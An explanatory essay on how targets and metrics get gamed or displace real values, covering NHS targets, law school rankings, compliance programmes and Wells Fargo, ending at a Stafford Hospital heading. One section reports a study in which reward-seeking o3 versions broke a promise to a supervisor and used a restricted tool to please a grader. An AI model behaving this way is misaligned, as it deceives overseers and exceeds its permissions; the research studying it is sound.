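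*Ratchet effects* arise when this year's result determines next year's target. A ward that could reach 98 per cent has a reason to stop at 91, because otherwise the board will expect 98 from then on. Bevan and Hood quote the advice that a wise Soviet director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Avoiding one of these effects tends to worsen the other, because a single target for all wards lets the best ones slacken, while separate targets based on each ward's past results encourage wards to hide what they can do.

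None of this requires bad people. Bevan and Hood distinguish four groups of staff: those who volunteer their own failures, those who report honestly but volunteer nothing, those who share the organisation's goals but will play the system if they have reason to, and a few who don't share its goals at all. They warn that a target can move people from the two honest groups into the third. A manager who honestly reports 75 per cent loses the bonus to a neighbour who reclassified 20 cases, and may reclassify cases too the next year. Separately, the staff's own values may change.

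### Ten hours for letters and conversations

A bonus can do harm even when nobody cheats and the measurement is perfectly accurate. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), an economic theory paper about workers who divide their attention between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, rewarding one draws effort away from the rest.

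Suppose a nurse has ten hours a week for patients who have suffered a serious error. She spends *x* hours on letters and *y* hours on conversations, and the value to the patients is √(*xy*), which is zero if she neglects either task completely.

| Hours on letters | Hours on conversations | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

An even split is best. If the hospital pays for letters alone and the nurse cares only about money, she will spend all ten hours on letters, however small the bonus, and the value will fall from 5 to 0. The board will still think the bonus was a great success, because the number of letters will double.

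Most nurses also care about their patients, which makes the damage more gradual. Suppose a nurse chooses her hours to maximise the value to patients plus her bonus, and she values the bonus for each hour of letters as much as *b* units of patient value. The value to patients is then 5/√(1 + *b*²). When *b* is 0.75, she spends eight hours on letters and the value is 4. When *b* is about 1.33, she spends nine hours and the value is 3. Without the bonus, she already worked the full ten hours and divided them well, so every increase in the bonus makes patients worse off.

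A bonus is more useful if it gets her to work more, and a modest one can then be better than either a large one or none. Suppose that without a bonus she gives these patients only six hours, three for each task, for a value of 3. A modest bonus might raise this to ten hours, eight for letters and two for conversation, for a value of 4. Patients gain overall, although they get less conversation. A large bonus would move all ten hours to letters, for a value of 0.

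A flat salary is best when the unmeasured task is essential, competes with the measured one for time, and already gets reasonable attention from workers without a bonus. Strong incentives are safer when the measure covers nearly everything that matters, or when the tasks help each other. If writing a letter prepared the nurse much better for the conversation, a bonus for letters could improve both. Holmström and Milgrom also consider dividing the work differently. The hospital could pay a clerk for each letter and give the nurse a monthly salary, so the bonus wouldn't take the nurse's time away from conversations.

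A hospital might instead try to measure both letters and conversations, but that works only if it can measure conversations about as accurately as it counts letters. Bevan and Hood conclude from the model that neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones will prevent significant distortion of the results.

### Ambulances, emergency departments and waiting lists

England's government tried strong incentives of this kind nationally. From 2001 it published a yearly star rating for each health care organisation, which combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single score but gave most weight to a few. Managers with poor results faced public shame and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Scotland and Wales had similar health services but did not adopt this regime, so they are useful for comparison.

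Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report that performance jumped once this target counted towards the star ratings. But there was evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. Their records had a suspicious spike at eight minutes and far fewer arrivals just afterwards. A service that reaches 60 per cent of patients in time and another 15 per cent slightly late can meet the target by rounding down the late times, without getting help to any patient sooner. The services also classified calls differently, counting fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls as life-threatening in some places and more than 50 per cent in others, so they were not all reporting on the same kind of patient.

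Emergency departments had a target for patients to leave within four hours of arriving. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients stayed longer, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. An improvement of that size is unlikely to be all gaming. But some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of letting them in. The waiting ambulances couldn't answer other calls, so meeting one target could make another harder to meet.

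Bevan and Hood point out that when a service meets a target, the government can't tell from that alone whether the service is doing well, has neglected what isn't measured, has met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or has falsified the data. One of their examples is a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that because of the target many practices would not book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. A patient who wanted to see a doctor the following week had to ring again then.

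The evidence on waiting for planned operations is much more favourable. The government lowered the maximum wait in steps, which OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* lists as 18 months in 2000, 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. Carol Propper and Matt Sutton compared England with Scotland, which had no such policy at the time. According to the University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?*, English waits fell relative to Scottish ones, for both the long waits the policy targeted and shorter ones. Hospitals had evidently not just moved effort from patients with short waits to those about to reach the limit.

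Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, suggest that targets may work where there is considerable agreement that performance needs to improve. They looked for the damage that the multitask model predicts, but found no sign that hospitals had diverted activity from less closely monitored care or that patients were in worse health when they left.

These results challenge the view that targets always backfire. The cases may have turned out differently partly because their measures differ. A shorter wait for a hip operation itself benefits the patient, so a hospital that reduces waits has already done some good, whatever its motives. An ambulance's early arrival also benefits the patient, but the ambulance services recorded their own times and decided which calls counted. The letter count is weak in both respects, because a prompt letter is worth little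 to a patient unless it is honest, and the staff who write the letters also decide which errors are serious.

### Surgeons who choose their patients

Rewarding an outcome instead of an output seems to avoid some of these problems, since a patient's survival matters more than any letter. But people who can't easily change the outcome may be able to change whose outcomes are counted. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart bypass surgery that adjusted death rates for how ill the patients were. The adjustment relied on patients' records, so a surgeon who examined a patient could notice risks it missed.

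Suppose two patients have identical medical records, and the official formula gives each a 5 per cent risk of dying in surgery. The surgeon can see that one of them is unusually frail and that her real risk is 15 per cent. Without the operation, her risk of dying is 30 per cent. Operating would halve that risk, but refusing would protect the surgeon's record, because the formula predicts only 5 deaths for every 100 patients as frail as she is, and the surgeon expects 15.

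In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues tested whether surgeons avoided sicker patients after New York and Pennsylvania introduced report cards on bypass surgery. They used data on elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. Because surgeons can turn patients away but can't choose who has a heart attack, the researchers followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, and compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. After the report cards came out, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier on average relative to those in other states. More patients had the operation, but the increase was among healthier people. Costs rose, and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients.

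The report cards also helped match patients with hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the policy had made patients worse off, at least in the short run. Their study covers only the first few years, and better risk adjustment would give surgeons less reason to turn people away. But someone who read only the report cards could not have discovered the harm, because the patients who suffered most included people who never had the operation and so never appeared in the figures.

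### Training an AI system on a grade

AI developers also reward a proxy when they train a model by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied *reward-seeking*, a related tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Like Kant's prudent shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business, a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as it believes good behaviour is rewarded, so the researchers changed that belief. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that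 the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results for versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers limit their conclusions to the coding and honesty tasks they tested, and they can't rule out that an unnoticed feature of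 the documents favoured the grader. But when they trained other models to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), the method correctly identified that party on short programming tasks.

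## When people adopt the measure as their own goal

Suppose Ruth, a ward manager, reclassifies late cases as minor errors to earn the hospital's bonus. She knows that no patient is better off, and the bonus hasn't changed her idea of honesty. Martin, who runs the next ward, doesn't manipulate his figures. But after three years of monthly reports, he thinks his ward is honest when its letter count is high and worries about its honesty when the count falls. If a colleague suggests delaying a letter until the family can take it in, Martin thinks that would make the ward less honest.

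Ruth is gaming the measure, and the board could stop her by auditing the records or dropping the bonus. Neither would change Martin, who has nothing to hide and now wants a high figure for its own sake. To tell the two apart, the board could look at what each does when sending a letter promptly would be bad for the patient and would earn no bonus.

### What counts as value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) sets out three conditions for what has happened to Martin. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, usually simpler and often a number. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life. In the paper's opening example, a couple on a long European holiday with a friend won't go to the opera because it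 involves too few steps, and they cancel dinners when their Fitbits show that they haven't reached the day's step goal.

Value capture can happen without a bonus. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life in its Human Development Index. The committee behind the index called the ranking a gross oversimplification in a long report published with it. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to move up the ranking, although doing so brought no concrete reward. Nguyen, who takes the example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, considers it value capture of whole governments. But a high rank also brings prestige, so some of those governments may have been more like Ruth than Martin.

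Much ordinary use of metrics isn't value capture. A woman who wants to feel better in her body may aim for a number of steps each day, because "feel better" is hard to act on. If she checks after a few months whether she does feel better, and would drop the step goal if she didn't, she is still pursuing her richer goal. An applicant who hopes to work on immigration reform can consult law school rankings, because a famous school would bring influence, and still choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism well. Learning a value from somebody else and then adapting it isn't value capture either. A friend may introduce you to jazz, and ten years later you may love quite different things in it.

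The change can be hard to detect, because people don't always describe their values differently afterwards. Nguyen distinguishes *wholesale capture*, in which people's stated values change, from *application capture*, in which people state the same values but use the metric to judge success from day to day. A scholar may always say that she cares about truth, yet judge each article by its citations. Martin would probably say that honesty is what matters most on his ward, so a staff survey about values would not reveal the problem. The board would learn more by asking him how he knows whether last month went well.

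### Law schools and their applicants

Nguyen's main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the rankings of American law schools in the magazine *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, with some specialising in academic research, others in corporate law, and others in serving their local community. Applicants read about these missions, talked to people and visited the schools, and in doing so they often had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal career.

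The magazine's formula gives most weight to the grades and test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that focused on serving a poor neighbourhood therefore fell in the rankings, and donations and student interest soon fell too. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools have since abandoned their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula.

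Many of the people responsible disliked what they were doing. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports that Espeland and Sauder interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members and concluded that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their position. Many schools also spent heavily to improve it, in a kind of arms race. Contexts' *Rating the Rankings* describes reactions to each year's results that range from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of dismissal, although most educators criticise the methods behind the rankings. The magazine and the American Bar Association tightened the reporting of graduate employment, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counts the same as one at a law firm. But Sauder says in GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) that people find ways to game each improvement.

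The schools' conduct could be gaming on a large scale, and Nguyen accepts that perverse incentives could explain it. A dean who resents the ranking and pursues it anyway knows what the school is giving up. The applicants are a clearer example of value capture. In the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied, a majority seemed to care about rank directly. They took it for granted that the aim was to get into the "best" school, and that the list determined which school that was.

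The evidence about applicants is also harder to interpret. Employers look at rankings, so an applicant who only wants a well-paid job has good reason to talk about little else. People who discuss their applications online may also be more preoccupied with rank than people who don't. To find out whether applicants want rank for its own sake, a researcher would have to ask whether they would still prefer the higher-ranked of two schools if employers treated both alike and the lower-ranked one suited them better. Incentives probably don't explain everything, though. Many applicants have no settled idea of the career they want, so they could adopt rank as a goal before working out one of their own.

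### Why choosing the metric doesn't remove the harm

People buy Fitbits because they want the motivation, so it isn't obvious what is wrong when they get it. In the abstract of a preprint, Nguyen described the harm as a loss of autonomy, because we outsource a central part of it, our continuing deliberation over exactly what we value. In the published article, Nguyen is "most undecided" about this explanation, because even very independent people get many of their values from others. Nguyen relies instead on deliberation producing values that fit the person who holds them.

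This argument draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks we learn what to value by trial. We adopt a goal, notice whether living by it is absorbing or dull, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty, as most new climbers do, and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much delicacy and control as he could, and he came home happy and restored. Someone who sticks to the official scale regardless of how climbing feels can't make that correction.

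Agreeing to the metric at the start doesn't help, because people agree to a whole package. Nguyen compares this with a software licence, which you can accept or refuse but not edit. Similarly, you can decide whether to wear a Fitbit but not how it counts.

Better metrics may not solve the problem, because the features that make a metric useful to a large institution also make it a poor fit for any one person. The historian Theodore Porter gives an example. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people who knew the district could say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can keep track of acres, but ten acres may or may not feed a family. The hospital's letter count resembles the acre, while a midwife's judgement that a mother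 has understood what went wrong is more like the hide, and she can't report it to head office as a number.

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) develops a comparison with games that the article makes only briefly. Many people love games, which also have scores. Players take on an artificial goal, enjoy knowing exactly how well they are doing, and drop the goal when the game ends. Like games, institutional metrics offer relief from complicated values, which helps explain why people adopt them as their own goals even when nobody pays them to. But grades and rankings have lasting consequences, and few people can opt out of them.

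### Managers who take the measure for the strategy

In *Lost in Translation*, the accounting researchers Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) study a related mistake they call *surrogation*, in which managers act as though a measure were the thing it represents. For example, a manager whose company tracks customer satisfaction with a survey may come to treat the score as satisfaction itself. In two experiments where participants made decisions as managers, surrogation was more common when their pay depended on a single measure of the company's strategy than when it depended on several. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive or made it costly to pursue the measure, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

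Choi and colleagues draw on attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager asks what the score is instead of whether customers are satisfied. Using several measures probably helps because their results sometimes conflict, so the manager remembers that none of them is satisfaction itself.

Some experiments don't separate this mistake from ordinary self-interest. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways to cut costs, all within the acceptable range for water quality but with possible risks for the very old, the very young and the ill. Half received a fixed sum, equivalent to $5, and half received 20 per cent of the savings. On a scale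 from 1 to 9, where a higher number meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. Whether the city council was rigid or flexible about costs made no significant difference. But the bonus paid people for choosing larger savings, so a participant who understood that savings aren't the same as good water, and wanted the money, would have made the same choice.

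Evidence from settings without a bonus is therefore more informative. *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and cognitive effort, found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay didn't depend on it. If that holds in hospitals, the board could affect how staff think about honesty just by posting the letter count on a noticeboard.

Gaming may also turn into surrogation. Jeremiah Bentley found that people whose pay depended on a measure distorted their decisions in order to raise it, and then came to believe more strongly that the measure drove the result they were supposed to achieve. Their beliefs may have shifted to spare them the discomfort of acting against their own judgement. If so, Ruth could become like Martin after a few years of bonuses, because she would find it unpleasant to keep thinking her work is a sham.

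Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Written explanations helped in Bentley's experiment. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* reports that managers distorted their decisions less when they could give reasons for them.
- Choosing the strategy also reduced surrogation in a follow-up by Choi and colleagues, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement* (2013). To their surprise, taking part in the deliberation without making the choice did not.
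- Flexible measures helped in the experiment reported in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), at least when the business environment was changing quickly and the investment decisions had opportunity costs.

The result about deliberation fits slightly awkwardly with Nguyen's emphasis on working out one's own values. Perhaps people think harder about a goal when they will have to answer for the choice. The experiments also concern a narrower problem than value capture, because they can show that someone confused a score with a strategy while working through a business case, but not that the person's values changed. Using several measures corrects only the confusion. Staff paid on those measures still have a reason to neglect whatever the measures don't cover, as in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model.

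### A fine for collecting children late

A payment can change how people see an obligation even if they never take an interest in a score. When parents at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, collected their children late, a teacher had to stay after closing time. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded the number of late parents for four weeks and then introduced a fine for the next twelve. According to Today in Econ (2007), the fine was 10 shekels per child for parents more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose to almost twice its earlier level, contrary to what economists would expect from a penalty, and it did not fall when the centres dropped the fine.

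The best-known explanation is that parents came to see the fine as a modest price for extra care. Before the fine, many had hurried because they felt obliged not to impose on a teacher. Living Economics points to details that made the fine look like a price. The centres added it to the monthly bill, charged the same however late the parent was, and did nothing to expose latecomers to other parents' disapproval. Economists say that such a payment *crowds out* the moral motive.

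Gneezy and Rustichini also argue that a penalty can change what people know. The agreement between parents and a centre rarely states what happens to those who are often late, so a parent might fear that the centre would eventually refuse to keep the child. A small fine suggests that nothing worse will happen, so a parent who never felt any obligation could rationally start coming later. Both explanations fit the finding that parents kept coming late after the fine ended. Their sense of obligation may not have come back, which would be a change in what they cared about, or they may only have remembered that the centre was unlikely to do anything worse than fine them.

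Fines do not always have this effect. When a French city later began to fine parents who collected their children late from municipal day-care centres, lateness fell over the first year. The city had included parents in the working group that prepared the scheme, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the city could exclude a child. The scheme differed from Haifa's in so many ways that nobody can say which differences mattered, but the comparison is a good reason not to treat crowding out as a law. If the hospital charged each ward £50 for a late letter and said nothing more, a busy ward might well decide that £50 was a fair price for the delay. It would be less likely to do so if managers also had to explain the delay to the patient.

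### What clear scores are good for

One defence of scores is that they help people do what they already want to do. Someone may intend to exercise more for years but start only when a watch counts their steps. Others use Duolingo, a language app that awards points, because they know they would otherwise give up. Choosing a score to overcome weakness of will arguably gives people more control over their lives. Nguyen grants much of this and does not claim that value capture is always wrong. In his view, people trade goals that fit them well for efficiency, and they tend to see the efficiency more clearly than what they lose. He has also heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten that larger goal. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is, because nobody has counted the users who kept the goal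 in mind.

Another reply is that the argument from fit works well when our own experience is good evidence about the goal, as it was for the climber who came home restored, but much less well for duties to other people. Suppose a surgeon sincerely believes that patients are happier not knowing about mistakes. His patients will be better off if he adopts the hospital's ten-day rule wholesale, however poorly it fits his personality. His relief at avoiding a painful conversation is no evidence that the patient didn't need it. He would need to hear from patients to refine his idea of honesty, and without that a crude external standard may be better than his own.

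Shared metrics also let people act together. Countries can divide up cuts in carbon emissions only if a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from. If each town defined sustainable living in its own way, the towns might have subtler values but couldn't tell whether total emissions were falling. Nguyen accepts that precise common targets are worth their drawbacks for emissions and vaccination.

The loss still occurs when the people affected write the targets themselves, a situation he calls *value swamping*. In a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, humanities staff worked together to protect their departments from budget cuts. They agreed on targets of 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to include creativity and a diversity of intellectual interests, but a changing group of representatives could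 not have tracked these over the years. These values were left out because the staff needed a goal that many people could follow in the same way.

### Different values at different scales

Nguyen proposes *value federalism*. In a federal country, some laws are national and others are set by states, counties or cities. He suggests we should likewise pursue some values at the largest scale, some in smaller communities and some alone, and keep standardised targets inside the collective projects that need them. A climate negotiator can count tonnes of carbon at work without judging her friendships by their emissions. In the hospital example, a national regulator could count letters while each ward worked out what an honest conversation with its own patients requires.

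This seems a sensible aim, and it avoids the mistake of rejecting every metric because some do harm. But federal countries have constitutions and courts to settle which level of government decides, and there is no equivalent for values. A person can take off a Fitbit, but a law school that ignores its ranking still loses donors and applicants. Its staff therefore can't limit the ranking's influence to where it belongs just by changing their own attitude. They would also need applicants, donors and employers to change theirs, or the magazine to stop publishing a single list.

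Smaller groups don't always have better values. A ward where everyone has learned to hide mistakes has values that suit its members and their circumstances, but its patients need an outside standard to protect them. For honesty, it would make more sense to set a national minimum that no ward may adjust and allow local judgement above it. The regulator could require that every patient be told the truth after a serious error, and let the midwife decide whether to tell a mother that night or in the morning, when her sister can be there.

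## What organisations lose when they count only outputs

A regulator that requires hospitals to tell patients the truth has to find out whether they do, and so does a hospital board that wants honest staff. Most large organisations try to find out by counting outputs, such as how many employees have completed ethics training, how many have signed the code of conduct, and how many have called the hotline for reporting wrongdoing. These figures take little effort to collect, but an honest company and a dishonest one can easily have the same ones.

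### Training, signatures and hotline calls

American companies have had a financial stake in such figures since 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines began offering much lower fines to firms with effective compliance programmes, which are systems for preventing and detecting misconduct. *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (Chen and Soltes, 2018) describes what firms offer as proof that their programmes work. Chen had advised the US Department of Justice on judging these programmes, and Soltes studies corporate misconduct at Harvard Business School.

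Firms usually cite completion rates as proof that training works, and may call a course effective once 90 or 95 per cent of employees finish it. Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee whom the US Department of Justice charged in 2012, had received seven training sessions and 35 reminders about the kind of bribery he went on to commit. Peterson later said that people could join a training call, give their names and put the phone aside. He had an obvious motive to belittle the training, but the attendance record would look the same whether or not he had listened. Chen and Soltes propose testing employees before and after a course and then following their conduct. If 93 per cent know the rules before the course and 95 per cent know them afterwards, the course has taught very little.

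A signed code of conduct gives the firm legal grounds to dismiss someone who breaks it, but is poor evidence that they have read it. Counts of punishments are also ambiguous. Five disciplined employees could be everyone who broke the rules or only a tenth of them, and Chen and Soltes have seen firms punish junior staff while protecting high earners.

Hotline calls are the hardest to interpret, because their number depends on how much wrongdoing people see and how willing they are to report it. Suppose 40 of the hospital's staff see something seriously wrong in one year and half of them call, making 20 calls. The hospital then punishes a nurse for calling. The next year 60 staff see something seriously wrong but only 9 call, so calls fall by 55 per cent while the number of staff who see wrongdoing rises by half.

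Chen and Soltes suggest using regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to judge whether a rise in hotline calls reflects more breaches or something else. If the number of potential callers, the working of the hotline and people's comfort in using it all stay the same, a rise in calls probably means more breaches. Comfort is the least reliable of these measures because firms assess it by survey, and Chen and Soltes warn that people who have seen wrongdoing may not answer questions about it. Test calls by a "mystery tester" are more reliable, but they show only whether the line works.

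The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied hotline records from American public companies and found that firms with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements over the next three years. A company that makes it safe to call probably does other things well too, so the calls may not have caused the difference. Still, a manager who takes a low number of reports as good news is probably mistaken.

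### What American prosecutors ask

In 2017 the Department of Justice published a list of questions, drafted by Chen, to help prosecutors judge compliance programmes. It was not meant as a checklist, but Soltes saw firms treat it as a manual and pick data that gave a flattering answer to each question. The department's latest general version, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), again rejects any rigid formula. Prosecutors are to consider whether a programme is well designed, whether the company gives it adequate resources and applies it in good faith, and whether it works in practice.

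Many of the detailed questions go beyond outputs. Has the company followed a hotline report from start to finish? Do employees know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it? Has anyone checked whether staff can meet their commercial targets while behaving ethically? How does the company measure its culture, and what has it done about the results? If a programme uncovered misconduct in time for the company to report and correct it, the department also treats that as a strong sign that the programme was working, so a company with ten known violations could do better than one with none.

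However, this kind of judgement takes time and expertise, and prosecutors use it only once they are investigating a company. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, since the answers affect charges and fines. But a completion rate is easier to fake than a hotline report that somebody has traced through the whole organisation.

The Department of Justice has kept this broad approach through later policy changes. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that under the department's 2026 enforcement policy, companies must still analyse the root causes of misconduct and run effective programmes suited to their risks. On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI. One of the officials responsible encouraged them to limit what AI agents are authorised to do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

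### Asking employees about the culture

Organisations use surveys to try to measure the conditions that counts miss. The best-known questionnaire on ethical culture, published by the Dutch business ethicist Muel Kaptein in 2008, has 58 statements covering eight conditions. These include whether the rules are clear, whether supervisors and senior managers set a good example, whether staff have the time and resources to do what the organisation expects, whether they can raise problems openly, and whether wrongdoing has consequences.

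In a later study of 301 groups of three people in one organisation, Kaptein found that six of the eight conditions were associated with less observed wrongdoing. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people who see a lot of wrongdoing may lose faith in their managers. In a survey of American employees, Kaptein found that several of the conditions were associated with more willingness to confront a wrongdoer, tell management or call a hotline, and less willingness to do nothing or go to outsiders. This helps explain why a better company may receive more hotline calls. However, the employees were reporting what they intended to do, and many had presumably never been in that situation.

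An older questionnaire, by Bart Victor and John Cullen, measures ethical climate, which is roughly what people in an organisation take into account when they make decisions. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues combined three decades of research on unethical choices at work. They found that such choices were more common where employees described a climate of self-interest, and less common where they described concern for others or for rules. Having a code of conduct made no detectable difference once other factors were taken into account, but enforcing one did. An organisation that counts only how many employees have signed its code therefore misses whether the code is enforced.

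Surveys therefore seem more informative than output counts, at least when staff can answer anonymously and nobody's bonus depends on the result. If the hospital paid ward managers for high scores on openness, a nurse who found it hard to speak up would also find it hard to say so in the survey.

### Six ratings of the same company

Investors judge companies from outside, often using ratings of their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading ESG raters and found that the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, have a correlation of about 0.99 between agencies.

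If scores follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores have a correlation of 0.54 will disagree about which of two randomly chosen companies is better roughly one time in three. With a correlation of 0.99, they would disagree less than one time in twenty.

Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. *Scope* is what a rater includes, such as whether lobbying counts. *Measurement* is which indicator a rater uses for the same thing, so one may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees. *Weight* is how much each category contributes to the total. Measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence, scope for 38 per cent and weight for 6 per cent.

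The small share for weight is surprising, given how easily a change of weights reversed the order of two hospital wards. The raters disagreed so much about the facts that agreeing on weights would have changed little, though weights can still matter in principle. Berg and colleagues also found a *rater effect*. A rater that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. A general impression of the company may have influenced the separate marks, much as an informant who likes someone tends to rate all their virtues too highly.

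EU Regulation 2024/3005 has applied to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings since July 2026. Raters must be authorised by the European Securities and Markets Authority or enter the market by another recognised route, and they must disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest. A rater that combines the three scores into one must disclose the weights. It must also disclose whether the rating concerns the company's effects on the world, the financial risks the company faces, or both. This is useful because many buyers assume that a high rating means a company does little harm, when it may only mean that environmental problems are unlikely to hurt its profits.

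The regulation doesn't impose a common method. That seems wise while nobody knows which method is best, but it leaves the largest source of disagreement mostly unchanged. An investor can now see more easily that one rater counts lawsuits and another counts resignations, but may still not know which company treats its workers better.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo measured its branches closely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, it agreed in 2016 to pay regulators $185 million after pressure led thousands of workers to open as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' authorisation. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned, draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

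The bank mainly counted products sold, such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. Daily scorecards compared each employee's sales with the plan, and daily and monthly reports ranked districts against each other. In early 2012 a banker could earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 for 11 and $800 for 13. Senior managers called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Staff who fell short risked poor reviews, and witnesses told the investigators that some lost their jobs.

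The bank did not measure whether customers wanted what they bought. Its closest measure was the *funding rate*, the share of new accounts into which the customer put more than a trivial sum. The bank had tracked this rate since the early 2000s to check the quality of sales, and from 2010 district managers could lose part of their bonus if it was under 85 per cent. The rate fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012.

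But the check became a target too. The head of the Arizona region told a manager that branches should stay above a guideline of 87.5 per cent, and mentioned the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts". This meant that accounts customers would never use were acceptable as long as there weren't too many of them. Some employees moved a customer's money into a second account, sometimes one the customer hadn't authorised, to make it look funded. The bank's consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that staff might have opened and funded in this way.

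Many people knew something was wrong. In 2004 an internal investigator wrote a memorandum on "gaming", which the bank defined as manipulating or misrepresenting sales to earn pay or meet goals. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and dismissals from 21 to a projected 223. That year Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the branch network, warned in an email that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". Regional leaders complained for years that the goals were too high. Allegations of misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013.

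The board did not know this partly because nobody had put the information together. Human resources had records of the cases but could not combine them. Lawyers dealt with each lawsuit as it came. The bank gave its divisions great independence, under the motto "run it like you own it", and the risk managers inside a division answered mainly to its head. The investigators also found that Tolstedt and her risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board. In May 2015 directors asked for the total across the branch network, but the presentation they received disclosed only 230. The true figure for 2014 alone was 1,327. The directors learned in September 2016, from the settlements with regulators, that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations in just over five years. Tolstedt, who declined to be interviewed for the investigation, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing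 a bank examination.

Executives also misread accurate figures. In November 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, asked how many people the bank was dismissing for these violations and learned that it was about 1 per cent of branch staff a year. He and Tolstedt took this as proof that almost everyone behaved well, but the figure covered only people who had been caught. If the bank caught one offender in five, 5 per cent of staff were breaking the rules each year. Years of good results in customer and employee surveys also reassured Stumpf, so surveys aren't a sufficient safeguard either, especially if they ask about satisfaction and not about pressure to cheat.

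The directors had a stake in what the investigation found. A paper for the California State Assembly explains that the "independent" directors were every member of the board except the bank's president, and that one of the four who oversaw the investigation chaired the board's Risk Committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, judged that the investigation had failed in all its aims, including finding the root causes. The investigation is least reliable on what the directors could have found out for themselves. Its figures on sales and dismissals depend less on the directors' word, and some of them embarrass the board.

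### Patients at Stafford Hospital

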